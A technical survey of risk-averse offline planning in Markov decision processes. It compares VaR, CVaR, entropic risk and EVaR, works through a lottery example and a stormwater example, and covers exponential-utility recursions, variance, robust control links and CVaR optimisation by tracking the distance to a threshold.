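# Planning Safe Policies from a Known Model of a Stochastic System

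## The model, the policy and the measures of risk

Risk-averse planning computes a decision rule that limits bad outcomes as well as doing well on average, for a system that behaves partly at random. A typical objective is to maximize the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Planning is offline when it ends before the system starts to act, so the planner works only from a model of the system or records of how it ran in the past. Methods come from operations research, control theory, reinforcement learning (the study of programs that improve their decisions from experience) and formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines).

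Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, list applications that include driving, the timing of liver transplants, HIV treatment and selling off investments. An average is a poor guide in such cases. Prashanth and Fu (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search*, illustrate why with a commuter who has an important early meeting. The commuter may well choose a route that is slower on average because it is unlikely to involve a huge delay behind an overturned lorry.

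### The model and the policy

Most of this work describes the system as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a starting state (or a probability for each possible starting state). It also has a table of probabilities $p(s,a,s')$, each giving the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a table of rewards $r(s,a,s')$ for the same steps.

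*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey from the perspective of control theory, uses a city's stormwater network as an example. Automated valves direct water through pipes, tanks and ponds. The water levels are the state, the valve settings are the action, and the randomness comes from rain. The reward can be minus the volume that spills into a combined sewer, which may carry untreated waste water into the environment. Control theorists usually minimise costs rather than maximise rewards, so they would count a spill of 5 units as a cost of 5 instead of a reward of −5.

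"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include any part of the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if more rain runs off wet ground than dry ground, the state must include soil moisture as well as the water levels.

A policy is a rule that picks the action. In its simplest form it is a table with one action for each state. The most general form takes the whole history of states and actions and gives a probability for each possible next action. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP produces runs, and each run has a return, the total of its rewards:

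$$X = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) use a sequence of pictures in their tutorial slides, *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, to show how randomness affects the return. The same policy, started from the same state, gives different returns on different trajectories, and these returns form a distribution. Choosing a policy therefore means choosing one of these distributions, and all methods of risk-averse planning depend on some way of ranking them.

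*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) distinguishes planning, where a model is available, from reinforcement learning, where the policy is learned from samples of interaction. Online learning keeps collecting samples from the real system, while offline learning uses a fixed set of records. The term "offline planning" covers both planning from a model and learning from fixed records, because in both cases the policy is complete before it is used on the real system.

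Trial and error on the real system is unacceptable when the errors are what the policy must prevent. A hospital cannot try random chemotherapy doses on patients, and a city cannot risk flooding its streets to test valve settings. Rare failures also take many runs to observe. If a failure has a chance of 1 in 1,000 per run, the system needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of showing it even once, and comparing two policies by their failure rates takes many more. Reinforcement learning needs extensive random exploration, as Rigter notes, so it usually runs in a simulator. This avoids the harm, but the simulator is itself a model, so a policy learned in it is only as trustworthy as the model's probabilities.

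### Value iteration

Suppose for the moment that only the average return counts. Value iteration then finds the best policy by working backwards from the end. Let $V_t(s)$ be the highest expected return obtainable from state $s$ at time $t$ onwards, with $V_T(s)=0$ because nothing remains to earn. For every earlier time,

$$V_t(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} p(s,a,s')\,\bigl( r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{t+1}(s') \bigr).$$

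For each action, the formula adds the reward of the step to the value of the next state and averages over the possible next states. The maximum over actions is the value of the current state, and the policy uses the action that attains it. If the run has no fixed end and $\gamma$ is below 1, the planner starts from any guess for $V$ and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

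With 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, there are $3^{200}$ ways to fill in the policy table, a number with 96 digits, but value iteration has to compute only 6,000 terms.

The best policy for the expected return needs to depend only on the current state and, when the run has a fixed end, on the time step. This follows from two facts about averages. By the tower property, the average return over whole runs equals the average, over next states, of the average return of the runs that continue from each one. And the reward earned so far adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change which action is best now.

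Hau and colleagues point out that the tower property fails for most measures of the risk of a whole run. Under some of them, no policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, and the best policy may even have to randomise. The best action can also depend on the reward earned so far. Suppose two runs have reached the same state, one of them 500 ahead and the other 500 behind. The run that is ahead can perhaps take a gamble with no danger of ending among the worst 5% of runs, while losing the same gamble would put the other run among them. The best action then differs between the two runs, but $V_t(s)$ can't represent the difference because it doesn't take the reward earned so far into account.

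### Randomness and ignorance

A planner can be unsure of the outcome for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the randomness of the system itself. Even if every probability in the MDP is right, the planner does not know whether it will rain heavily on Tuesday. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true model, for example because the planner has estimated the frequency of heavy rain from ten years of records. More data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

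Aleatoric luck averages out over many runs, so an operator who runs the same policy 10,000 times may reasonably care about little besides the mean. But an error in the model pushes all 10,000 runs in the same direction, so its effect remains in the average.

Rigter matches two families of methods to this distinction. Robust methods take a set of plausible MDPs, called the uncertainty set, without assigning them probabilities, and look for the policy with the highest expected return in the worst-case MDP. They guard against epistemic uncertainty but are risk-neutral about chance outcomes, because they consider only the mean return within each MDP. Risk-sensitive methods summarise the distribution of outcomes as a single number that gives bad outcomes extra weight. The match is loose, because a planner who assigns a probability to each candidate model can apply a risk measure to the mixture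 and so account for both chance and epistemic uncertainty, as Rigter does in one part of the thesis. The risk measures defined next take the model's probabilities as given, and planning when those probabilities are themselves uncertain requires additional methods.

### Four measures of risk

A small example, the 5% lottery, shows how the measures differ. Option A pays 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. Option B pays 3 for certain. The mean of A is 4.5, so a planner who compares only the means chooses A.

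The value at risk, or VaR, is a quantile of the return. For a share $\alpha$ of worst outcomes, Hau and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup\{z : P(X < z) \le \alpha\},$$

the highest bar $z$ that the return misses with probability at most $\alpha$. Option A misses a bar of 10 only 5% of the time, so its 10% VaR is 10. That is far above the 3 of option B, and A wins again. The trouble is that the size of the loss never enters. With −1,000,000 in place of −100, the 10% VaR of A would still be 10. It also jumps. At a level of 4% the bar has to drop below the gain altogether, and the VaR of A is −100. VaR has a close relative in the chance constraint, a requirement that the probability of an unwanted event stay below a stated limit. A chance constraint fixes the bar and limits the probability, whereas VaR fixes the probability and finds the bar.

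The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The worst 10% of option A consists of the 5% that lose 100 and another 5% that gain 10, and the average of the two is −45. Now B is better by a wide margin. The formula that planners use is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{z}\Bigl( z - \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,E\bigl[\max(z - X,\, 0)\bigr] \Bigr).$$

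The expectation is the average shortfall below a trial bar $z$. With $z=10$, option A falls short by 110 in 5% of cases, so its average shortfall is 5.5. Dividing by 0.1 gives 55, and subtracting this from the bar gives $10-55=-45$. No other bar gives a higher result, and the best bar is always the VaR. The formula turns an awkward tail average into an ordinary expectation plus a search over one number. Some papers call the average of the worst 5% a 95% CVaR, while others call it a 5% CVaR.

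CVaR is also the lowest mean obtainable by reweighting the outcomes if no probability may grow by more than a factor of $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=10\%$, the chance of the loss in option A can rise from 5% to 50%, and the mean under even odds of −100 and 10 is again −45. At $\alpha=1$ CVaR equals the mean, and as $\alpha$ falls to 0 it approaches the worst possible return. Option A beats the certain 3 only when $\alpha$ is close to 1. At $\alpha=75\%$ its CVaR is already down to 2.67.

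The entropic risk measure, or ERM, weights outcomes smoothly instead of cutting off a tail. With a parameter $\beta>0$ that grows with caution,

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log E\bigl[e^{-\beta X}\bigr].$$

The exponential inflates low returns, the expectation averages the inflated values, and the logarithm converts the result back to the units of the reward. As $\beta$ goes to 0, the ERM approaches the mean. For small $\beta$ it is close to the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance. Many people read it that way, but this can mislead when losses are rare and large. For option A at $\beta=0.01$, the approximation gives 1.63, but the true value is 0.45. At $\beta=0.1$ the true value is −70. The two options tie near $\beta=0.0045$, a figure that people are unlikely to name in advance. That figure also depends on the currency, because $\beta$ is measured in units of one over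 the reward, whereas a level such as "the worst 10%" is the same in any currency.

The entropic value at risk, or EVaR, puts the familiar $\alpha$ back. For each $\beta$ it takes the ERM, adds the negative number $(\log\alpha)/\beta$ as a penalty, and keeps the best result:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\beta>0}\Bigl(\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) + \frac{\log \alpha}{\beta}\Bigr).$$

EVaR is the tightest lower bound on CVaR that can be derived from the ERM at level $\alpha$. It is the lowest mean over all reweightings whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true probabilities (the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, taken under the new ones) is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. CVaR is the lowest mean over reweightings in which no ratio exceeds $1/\alpha$. These all meet the divergence limit too, so EVaR is the minimum over a larger set and cannot be higher than CVaR.

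EVaR can be much lower than CVaR at the same $\alpha$. For option A at 10%, the chance of the loss can rise to about 88.5% under the budget, and the EVaR is −87.4, equal to a CVaR at a level of about 5.6%. An $\alpha$ of 10% in EVaR therefore does not mean the worst 10% of outcomes, and a planner who replaces CVaR with EVaR at the same $\alpha$ is being more cautious than that number suggests. The advantage of EVaR is computational and comes from its link to the ERM.

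| Measure | Option A | Option B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 3 | A |
| VaR, 10% | 10 | 3 | A |
| ERM, β = 0.01 | 0.45 | 3 | B |
| CVaR, 10% | −45 | 3 | B |
| EVaR, 10% | −87.4 | 3 | B |
| Worst outcome | −100 | 3 | B |

Any of these numbers can serve as the objective or as a constraint. For example, a planner can maximize the mean while keeping the CVaR above a floor.

### Coherence

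With so many candidates, it helps to ask what any sensible measure of risk ought to satisfy. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties and gave the name "coherent" to measures that have all of them. In terms of rewards, they are these:

- A return that is at least as high as another in every case has at least as high a value.
- A certain bonus of 5 raises the value by exactly 5.
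- Doubling every payoff doubles the value.
- Two returns held together are worth at least the sum of their separate values, so pooling never creates extra risk.

CVaR and EVaR are coherent, but VaR is not, because it breaks the pooling rule. Take two independent copies of option A at a level of 7%. Each copy alone has a VaR of 10. The chance that at least one of them loses is 9.75%, which is more than 7%, so the VaR of the pair is −90 instead of 20, the sum of the separate VaRs. A planner who checks only the VaR of each component can therefore approve every one and still end up with a bad system.

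The ERM breaks the doubling rule. At $\beta=0.005$ option A is worth 2.80, but doubling all payoffs lowers its value to 0.90 instead of raising it to 5.60. It is debatable whether this is a defect, since a loss twice as large can easily be more than twice as harmful to someone who has to survive it.

The mean minus a multiple of the variance has a flaw that is much harder to defend, because it can rank one return below another that is worse in every case. Wang and Chapman give an example that, converted to rewards, compares a certain return of −1.2 with a random return spread evenly between −1 and 1. The random return is always better, but with a weight of 4 on the variance it scores −1.33, below the certain return's −1.2. Variance also counts better-than-expected outcomes as risk, which makes no sense for water levels, since a tank that is emptier than expected harms nobody.

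Artzner and colleagues also showed that every coherent measure equals the lowest mean over some set of probability distributions, as with the reweightings behind CVaR and EVaR. A planner who maximises a coherent measure therefore also protects the mean against a specific set of errors in the probabilities. Hau and colleagues note that banking regulation has adopted CVaR as a standard, and Wang and Chapman attribute its growing popularity in autonomous systems to its axiomatic basis and plain meaning.

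These definitions all concern a single random number, but a run of an MDP has many steps. A static risk measure applies once, to the return of the whole run. The result is easy to interpret, but the planner generally has to track extra information, such as the reward accumulated so far. A nested risk measure applies at every step to the risk-adjusted value of what follows. This suits a backward recursion like value iteration, but the result is hard to interpret.

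### Worst case, average and the ground between

Wang and Chapman sort the history of the field into three overlapping approaches. Engineers concerned with safety traditionally planned for the worst case. They set bounds on every disturbance, such as gusts striking an aircraft, and look for the policy with the best result under the most damaging disturbances within those bounds, without using probabilities. Wang and Chapman report that this approach has had tremendous success in aerospace. It suits problems where the bounds are trustworthy and do not shift unexpectedly over time, and where the resulting policy is not too cautious to use. The 5% lottery shows how easily caution can become excessive. The worst outcome of A is −100, so B is the better choice by this standard, and would remain so even if its outcome were −99 for certain.

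The risk-neutral approach maximises the expected return, often using value iteration. Wang and Chapman also classify methods that minimise the probability of a harmful event as risk-neutral, because a probability is the mean of a variable that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not. These methods do not account for how severe the event is. If every policy lets some water overflow in a heavy storm, all policies have the same probability of overflow, even if the volumes differ.

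Risk-averse planning lies between the two, and its first ideas came from economics. Daniel Bernoulli wrote in 1738 about people who value the same reward differently. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern treated expected utility in decision-theoretic terms in 1944, and in the 1950s Harry Markowitz used variance to measure risk in choosing investments. In 1972, Howard and Matheson applied risk aversion to sequential decisions by solving finite MDPs with an exponential utility, the function behind the ERM. Solutions for linear systems with Gaussian noise appeared at about the same time. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh also list the variance of the return, from 1982, and percentile performance, from 1995, among the early criteria.

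Matthias Heger introduced several such measures to machine learning in 1994, including one that resembles VaR. The concept of coherence came from finance in 1999, and the modern form of CVaR followed a few years later. Before then, exponential utility was usually the preferred measure. Wang and Chapman found that it was still the most common measure in work on autonomous systems, followed by CVaR, and that nested measures had become more common since about 2010.

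Computational difficulty held the field back more than a lack of definitions did. In 2017, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh still listed as an open question how to construct criteria that are both conceptually meaningful and computationally tractable, and they described the results so far as mainly negative. Exponential utility was the early exception in tractability, because a planner can optimise it by a backward recursion over the original states that is almost as simple as value iteration.

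## Exponential utility and the entropic risk measure

Howard and Matheson scored each run by an exponential utility, $-e^{-\beta X}$, and looked for the policy with the highest average score. The ERM converts that average back into units of reward, so the same policy maximises both. The method relies on the exponential turning a sum into a product. If a run earns 4 in its first step and $Y$ afterwards, then $e^{-\beta(4+Y)}=e^{-4\beta}\,e^{-\beta Y}$, and the planner can work on the second factor without knowing the first.

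Let $W_t(s)$ be the smallest value of $E[e^{-\beta Y}]$ that any policy can reach from state $s$ at time $t$, where $Y$ is now the reward still to come. At the end nothing remains to earn, so $W_T(s)=1$. For every earlier time,

$$W_t(s)=\min_a \sum_{s'} p(s,a,s')\,e^{-\beta r(s,a,s')}\,W_{t+1}(s').$$

This is value iteration with the reward multiplying instead of adding. The planner minimises because a small $W$ means high returns. Setting $V_t=-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log W_t$ gives the same recursion in units of reward:

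$$V_t(s)=\max_a\; -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}p(s,a,s')\,e^{-\beta\,(r(s,a,s')+V_{t+1}(s'))}.$$

The right-hand side is the ERM of the sum of the next reward and the next state's value. One backward pass takes about as much computation as ordinary value iteration, and the resulting policy depends only on the state and the time step.

In the 5% lottery at $\beta=0.002$, the average of $e^{-\beta X}$ is 0.9923 for option A and 0.9940 for option B, so A is preferred because its average is lower. At $\beta=0.01$ the averages are 0.9955 and 0.9704, so B is preferred. The preference switches near $\beta=0.0045$.

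Now suppose the planner faces the same choice in many rounds. Each round multiplies $W$ by its own factor, so the value of $\beta$ at which the planner switches from A to B stays at 0.0045 however many rounds remain and however much the run has won or lost. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel describe this as constant risk sensitivity in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*. The planner doesn't need to track past rewards, since it takes the same action whether a run is 500 ahead or 500 behind. But constant risk sensitivity is a strong assumption about what people want. Over 10,000 independent rounds, A earns 45,000 on average, and the chance that it earns less than the 30,000 B earns is below one in ten million. A planner with $\beta=0.01$ still chooses B every time, because the ERM of 10,000 copies of A is 10,000 times 0.45, or only 4,500.

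### Which objectives need no memory

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which other objectives a planner can maximise by working backwards in this way. They considered undiscounted MDPs with a fixed number of steps, and objectives that change only slightly when the distribution of returns changes slightly. They proved that the only objectives that work in every such MDP are the mean, the exponential utilities, and objectives that rank distributions of returns in the same order as one of these. This holds even if the planner stores the whole distribution of future returns for each state.

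The proof uses two conditions that any such objective must meet. The first is independence, which requires that if one distribution of returns is better than another, it stays better after each is mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportions. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a continuous objective that meets this condition ranks returns by the average of some utility function. The second condition is that adding the same constant to two returns must not reverse their order, because otherwise the best action would depend on the reward earned so far. Only linear and exponential utility functions meet this second condition.

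CVaR passes the test with the constant but fails independence. Suppose 90% of runs earn 1,000 and stop, while the other 10% reach a state that offers the 5% lottery. At the start, with $\alpha=10\%$, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that reach the lottery. They average 4.5 under A and 3 under B, so the planner prefers A. But once a run reaches the lottery, the CVaR of A is −45, so the planner prefers B. A backward recursion must choose between A and B at the lottery before the probability of reaching it is known. Under the ERM, the runs that earn 1,000 add the same amount to both averages of $e^{-\beta X}$, so the order cannot change.

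Defourny and colleagues constructed a small MDP where the loss from planning backwards is measurable. The agent makes two decisions and must maximise its mean return while keeping the probability of a positive return at 50% or more. The best policy randomises in one state and earns 1.32 on average. The planner can work backwards if it imposes the 50% requirement separately in each intermediate state. This method earns 1.29 if the policy may randomise, but only 0.92 if it may not, although the best deterministic policy earns 1.12.

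They also argue that the objective itself may be at fault. In the example above, a planner who picks A is taking account of runs that earned 1,000, even though that outcome is no longer possible once this run has reached the lottery. This objection is fair for someone who lives through a single run, but weaker for an operator who has promised a given tail average over a whole fleet, because other machines in the fleet do experience those other runs.

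### Variance

For variance, evaluating a policy is different from finding the best one. In 1982, Sobel gave a recursion for the variance of the return under a fixed policy. In the undiscounted case, the variance of the return from a state is the average of the variances at the next states, plus the variance across those states of the sum of the reward and the next state's mean return. A planner can compute this in one backward pass by storing a mean and a variance for each state.

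Optimisation fails because the second term depends on differences between the next states. In one example, the objective is the mean minus 0.2 times the variance. A fair coin sends the agent either to an end state with no reward or to a state where it can accept a reward of 20 or refuse it. Both options are certain in that state, so accepting is better. From the start, however, accepting gives a mean of 10 and a variance of 100, for a score of −10, while refusing gives 0. The objective therefore favours refusing the 20, because this makes the return the same in every run. The ERM with $\beta=0.4$, whose small-$\beta$ approximation has the same weight on variance, gives 1.73 for accepting and 0 for refusing.

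Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2011 that finding the policy with the highest mean under a limit on the variance is NP-hard, even with a fixed number of steps. No known algorithm solves such a problem in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also showed that policies that randomise or use the history can beat policies that do neither. Exact methods exist, but their running time grows with the magnitude of the rewards.

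### Linear systems and the worst case

Control engineers arrived at the exponential by another route. In 1973 Jacobson studied systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, and minimised the average of the exponential of the cost. The simplest case has a single number as its state, say how far a water level is from its target:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the correction and $w_t$ is normal noise with variance 1. The reward in each step is $-(x_t^2+u_t^2)$.

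Suppose the future is worth $-Kx^2$ from the next state $x$, apart from a constant. The next state is $m+w$, with $m=x_t+u_t$, and the Gaussian integral gives

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta\bigl(-K(m+w)^2\bigr)=-\frac{K}{1-2\beta K}\,m^2+\text{constant},\qquad 2\beta K<1.$$

Caution therefore increases $K$ by a factor of $1/(1-2\beta K)$ at every step, and the rest of the calculation is the same as in risk-neutral control. The best policy is still a proportional rule, $u_t=-kx_t$. Unlike in the risk-neutral problem, $k$ depends on the size of the noise, because the 2 in the denominator is twice the noise variance, which is 1 here.

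The formula fails when $2\beta K$ is 1 or more. The probability density of a disturbance $w$ falls like $e^{-w^2/2}$, but the exponential of its cost grows like $e^{\beta Kw^2}$, so the average is infinite. All controllers then have an ERM of minus infinity, and the planner can't use it to choose between them. Whittle, who developed the theory from 1981, called this a neurotic breakdown. In this system it happens for any $\beta$ above 0.25 if the run is long enough.

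A link to worst-case control explains why the breakdown happens at $\beta=0.25$. The inflated $K$ is also the solution of a game in which an opponent picks $w$ to maximize the damage minus a penalty of $w^2/(2\beta)$. Greater caution lowers this penalty. H-infinity control, a worst-case method without probabilities, looks for a controller that keeps the total cost below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance, whatever the disturbances are. Glover and Doyle showed in 1988 that the two theories lead to the same controllers. In the example, the controller for a given $\beta$ guarantees a multiple of at most $1/(2\beta)$ when the level starts on target. At $\beta=0.25$ this bound is 2, the smallest multiple that any controller can guarantee, so a larger $\beta$ would require a guarantee that no controller can provide.

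For long runs of this example the numbers are as follows.

| β | Correction k | Average cost per step | Worst cost per unit of squared disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.125 | 0.76 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 2.28 |
| near 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The last row is easy to check. With $k=1$, each disturbance $w$ moves the level by $w$, which adds $w^2$ to the cost, and cancelling it adds another $w^2$. The strongest worst-case guarantee raises the average cost by about 24%, while the first half of the range of $\beta$ gives more than half of the protection and raises the average cost by about 3%.

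In finite MDPs, the ERM is also linked to the worst case. The overview *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) credits Coraluppi and Marcus with connecting it to a minimax criterion in 1999. With finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, the return has a lowest possible value, so the ERM stays finite and approaches that value as $\beta$ grows. Breakdown can still occur when the run has no fixed end.

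### Runs with no fixed end

The two usual ways to keep the total reward of an endless run finite are to let the run stop at random and to shrink later rewards with a discount factor. Both give the same mean if the discount factor equals the chance of continuing after each step. Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024), in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR*, show that they can give different results under risk aversion. Their example has one state, one action, a reward of −0.2 per step, and a discount factor or continuation chance of 0.9. With discounting, the return is always −2, so the ERM is −2 for every $\beta$. With random stopping, the mean is still −2, but some runs last much longer than others. The ERM is −2.9 at $\beta=0.3$ and −6.1 at $\beta=0.5$. Above about $\beta=0.53$ it is minus infinity, because $0.9\,e^{0.2\beta}$ exceeds 1 and the exponential weight on longer runs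 grows faster than their probability shrinks. A modeller who replaces random stopping with discounting therefore removes a risk that the planner should account for.

An advantage of random stopping is that the best policy can be stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. Su and colleagues prove this for undiscounted rewards when every stationary policy eventually reaches the end state and the best ERM is finite. Earlier results required the rewards to be all positive or all negative, but this proof allows a mix, which matters when some states are better than stopping and others are worse. Value iteration, policy iteration and linear programming still work with small changes, though policy iteration needs a starting policy with a finite ERM, and Su and colleagues know of no practical way to find one.

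Discounting removes the stationary policy. For any positive constant $c$, the definition of the ERM gives

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(cX)=c\,\mathrm{ERM}_{c\beta}(X),$$

so moving the discount factor outside the ERM changes $\beta$ to $\gamma\beta$. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, apply this at every step and get

$$V_t(s)=\max_a \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^t}\bigl(r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_{t+1}(s')\bigr).$$

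The effective $\beta$ at step $t$ is $\beta\gamma^t$. Discounting makes later gambles smaller in present terms, and an exponential utility is closer to risk-neutral for small gambles. If the agent faces the 5% lottery at every step with $\beta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the best plan is to take B from step 0 to step 15 and A from step 16 on, so the agent must know what step it is on even though the lottery never changes.

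A planner who restarts the calculation each day at $\beta=0.01$ is always on step 0 and so never switches to A. To follow the original plan, the new calculation at step $t$ has to start from $\beta\gamma^t$. It is debatable whether caution should fade at all, since a flood in ten years is no smaller than a flood today. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studies applying the ERM with a constant $\beta$ at every step, which gives a nested measure whose value is no longer the ERM of the discounted return.

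Fading makes infinite-horizon problems easier to solve. Hau and colleagues plan with the recursion for the first $T'$ steps and then switch to the best risk-neutral policy. The loss in ERM is at most $\beta\gamma^{2T'}\Delta^2/8$, where $\Delta$ is the range of possible returns. For the repeated lottery, 85 steps are enough to bring this bound below 1. If they switched to an arbitrary policy instead, they would need to plan at least twice as many steps for the same accuracy.

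### Reaching EVaR through the ERM

EVaR fails the independence condition, but a planner can maximise it without tracking past rewards. EVaR is the highest value over $\beta$ of the ERM minus the penalty $\log(1/\alpha)/\beta$. The planner can maximise over policies and $\beta$ in either order, so it fixes $\beta$, finds the best policy for the ERM, subtracts the penalty, and repeats for other values of $\beta$. The policy with the highest result is best for EVaR and has the same simple form as an ERM policy. Hau and colleagues showed this for discounted rewards, where the policy depends on the state and the time step. Su and colleagues showed it for total rewards, where the policy can be stationary.

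The result as a function of $\beta$ may have several peaks, so a local search can stop at the wrong one. Hau and colleagues instead use a grid in which neighbouring values of $1/\beta$ differ by $\delta/\log(1/\alpha)$, so the penalty changes by exactly $\delta$ from one point to the next. The best ERM cannot increase as $\beta$ rises, so no $\beta$ between two grid points can give a result more than $\delta$ better than the smaller of the two $\beta$ values gives. The grid starts at $\beta=8\delta/\Delta^2$, below which the ERM is within $\delta$ of the mean, and stops where the penalty has shrunk to $\delta$.

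They tested the method on five small problems at $\alpha=10\%$, with 100 steps and 100,000 simulated runs per policy. It typically solved 20 to 50 ERM problems and took 1 to 6.4 seconds. In one inventory problem, its policy had an EVaR of 67.4, against 40.6 for the risk-neutral policy and 50.7 for an ERM policy with $\beta=0.5$. In a machine-replacement problem, the risk-neutral policy had a slightly higher EVaR, −6.53 against −6.73. In a problem about swimming against a river current, keeping $\beta$ constant over time instead of letting it decrease lowered the EVaR from 303 to 217.

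The policies also did well on CVaR, the measure most users want. In the same inventory problem, CVaR rose from 52.3 to 76.6. The improvement was tiny in two other problems, and in a gambling problem a slower method that targets CVaR directly reached 8.27, compared with 7.87 for these policies. A policy's CVaR is always at least as high as its EVaR, but the policy with the highest EVaR may not have the highest CVaR.

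The caution can also be severe. Su and colleagues give a gambler up to 7 units of capital and bets that win 68% of the time. The gambler may quit at any point, and going broke scores −1. At $\alpha=20\%$, the best EVaR policy never bets. At 40%, it bets one unit at a time and quits if only 1 unit is left, so it never goes broke. At 70% and 90%, it plays until it reaches 7 units or loses everything.

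### Choosing beta

The parameter $\beta$ depends on the unit of reward. This is the usual complaint about it, but a planner who switches from dollars to cents only has to divide $\beta$ by 100.

A change in the real stakes is harder to deal with. Someone who is indifferent between A and a certain 3 has a $\beta$ of about 0.0045. If the payoffs of A are multiplied by ten, so that it pays 100 or loses 1,000, the same $\beta$ values it at about −360. Few people who would just accept 3 for the small lottery would pay 360 to escape the large one. A $\beta$ inferred from small choices is therefore a poor guide to large ones, and it needs to be inferred from choices about losses of the size that the system can cause. Very large values of $\beta$ also cause a computational problem. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) plans from simulated steps,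 and its error bound grows exponentially with $\beta$.

There is also no general way to convert a level such as "the worst 10%" into a value of $\beta$. For option A, EVaR at 10% corresponds to $\beta=0.045$, ten times the point of indifference, but a different distribution of returns would give a different $\beta$. Hau and colleagues had to choose $\beta=0.5$ arbitrarily for their ERM comparison.

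*Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to choose $\beta$ by computing the best policies for all its values. A finite MDP has only finitely many such policies, because a small change in $\beta$ usually leaves every action unchanged. The algorithm uses the gap between the best and second-best actions to calculate how far $\beta$ can move without changing the policy, then moves $\beta$ by that amount. For a shop that holds up to 10 items and reorders over 10 periods, there are 20 such policies. The planner can then compute each policy's return distribution and select a policy by whatever measure matters to the user.

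For the shop, selecting by the 5% CVaR gives 32.54, compared with 32.28 from optimising EVaR and 31.45 from the risk-neutral policy, so the gain is small. The differences are larger for rare failures. The risk-neutral policy earns no more than a quarter of the best possible mean in 111 runs per million, and the best of the 20 policies does so in about 13. A policy that also depends on the reward earned so far can reduce this to 0.6 per million. Marthe and colleagues attribute the gap to the shop's frequent, variable rewards, which leave runs in the same state at very different distances from the threshold. The gap can become insignificant in tasks where rewards are scarce and come mainly from reaching a goal.

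## Optimising the worst share of returns by tracking the reward earned so far

CVaR fails the independence condition, so no backward recursion over the original states can maximise it in every MDP. A recursion does work if the state includes one extra number. The method starts from the formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, in which CVaR is the highest value, over trial thresholds $z$, of $z$ minus $1/\alpha$ times the average shortfall below $z$. If $z$ is fixed, the policy affects only the average shortfall, which is an ordinary expected value. The planner can maximise over thresholds and policies in either order, so

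$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X^\pi)=\max_z\Bigl(z-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi E\bigl[\max(z-X^\pi,0)\bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $X^\pi$ is the return under policy $\pi$. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria*, turned the right-hand side into a planning method. The planner fixes $z$, finds the policy with the smallest average shortfall, and then searches over $z$.

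### The remaining distance to the threshold

The extra number is the remaining distance $d$, the amount that the run still has to earn to reach $z$. It starts at $z$, and a reward of $r$ changes it to $d-r$. With discounting it changes to $(d-r)/\gamma$, because a unit of reward in the next step is worth only $\gamma$ units now. Let $W_t(s,d)$ be the smallest average shortfall that any policy can reach from state $s$ with distance $d$ remaining. At the end $W_T(s,d)=\max(d,0)$, and for every earlier time

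$$W_t(s,d)=\gamma\,\min_a\sum_{s'}p(s,a,s')\,W_{t+1}\Bigl(s',\tfrac{d-r(s,a,s')}{\gamma}\Bigr).$$

Bäuerle and Ott proved that the policy from this recursion, which depends only on the state, the remaining distance and the time step, does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history. Randomising is also unnecessary, because the problem for a fixed $z$ is an ordinary MDP.

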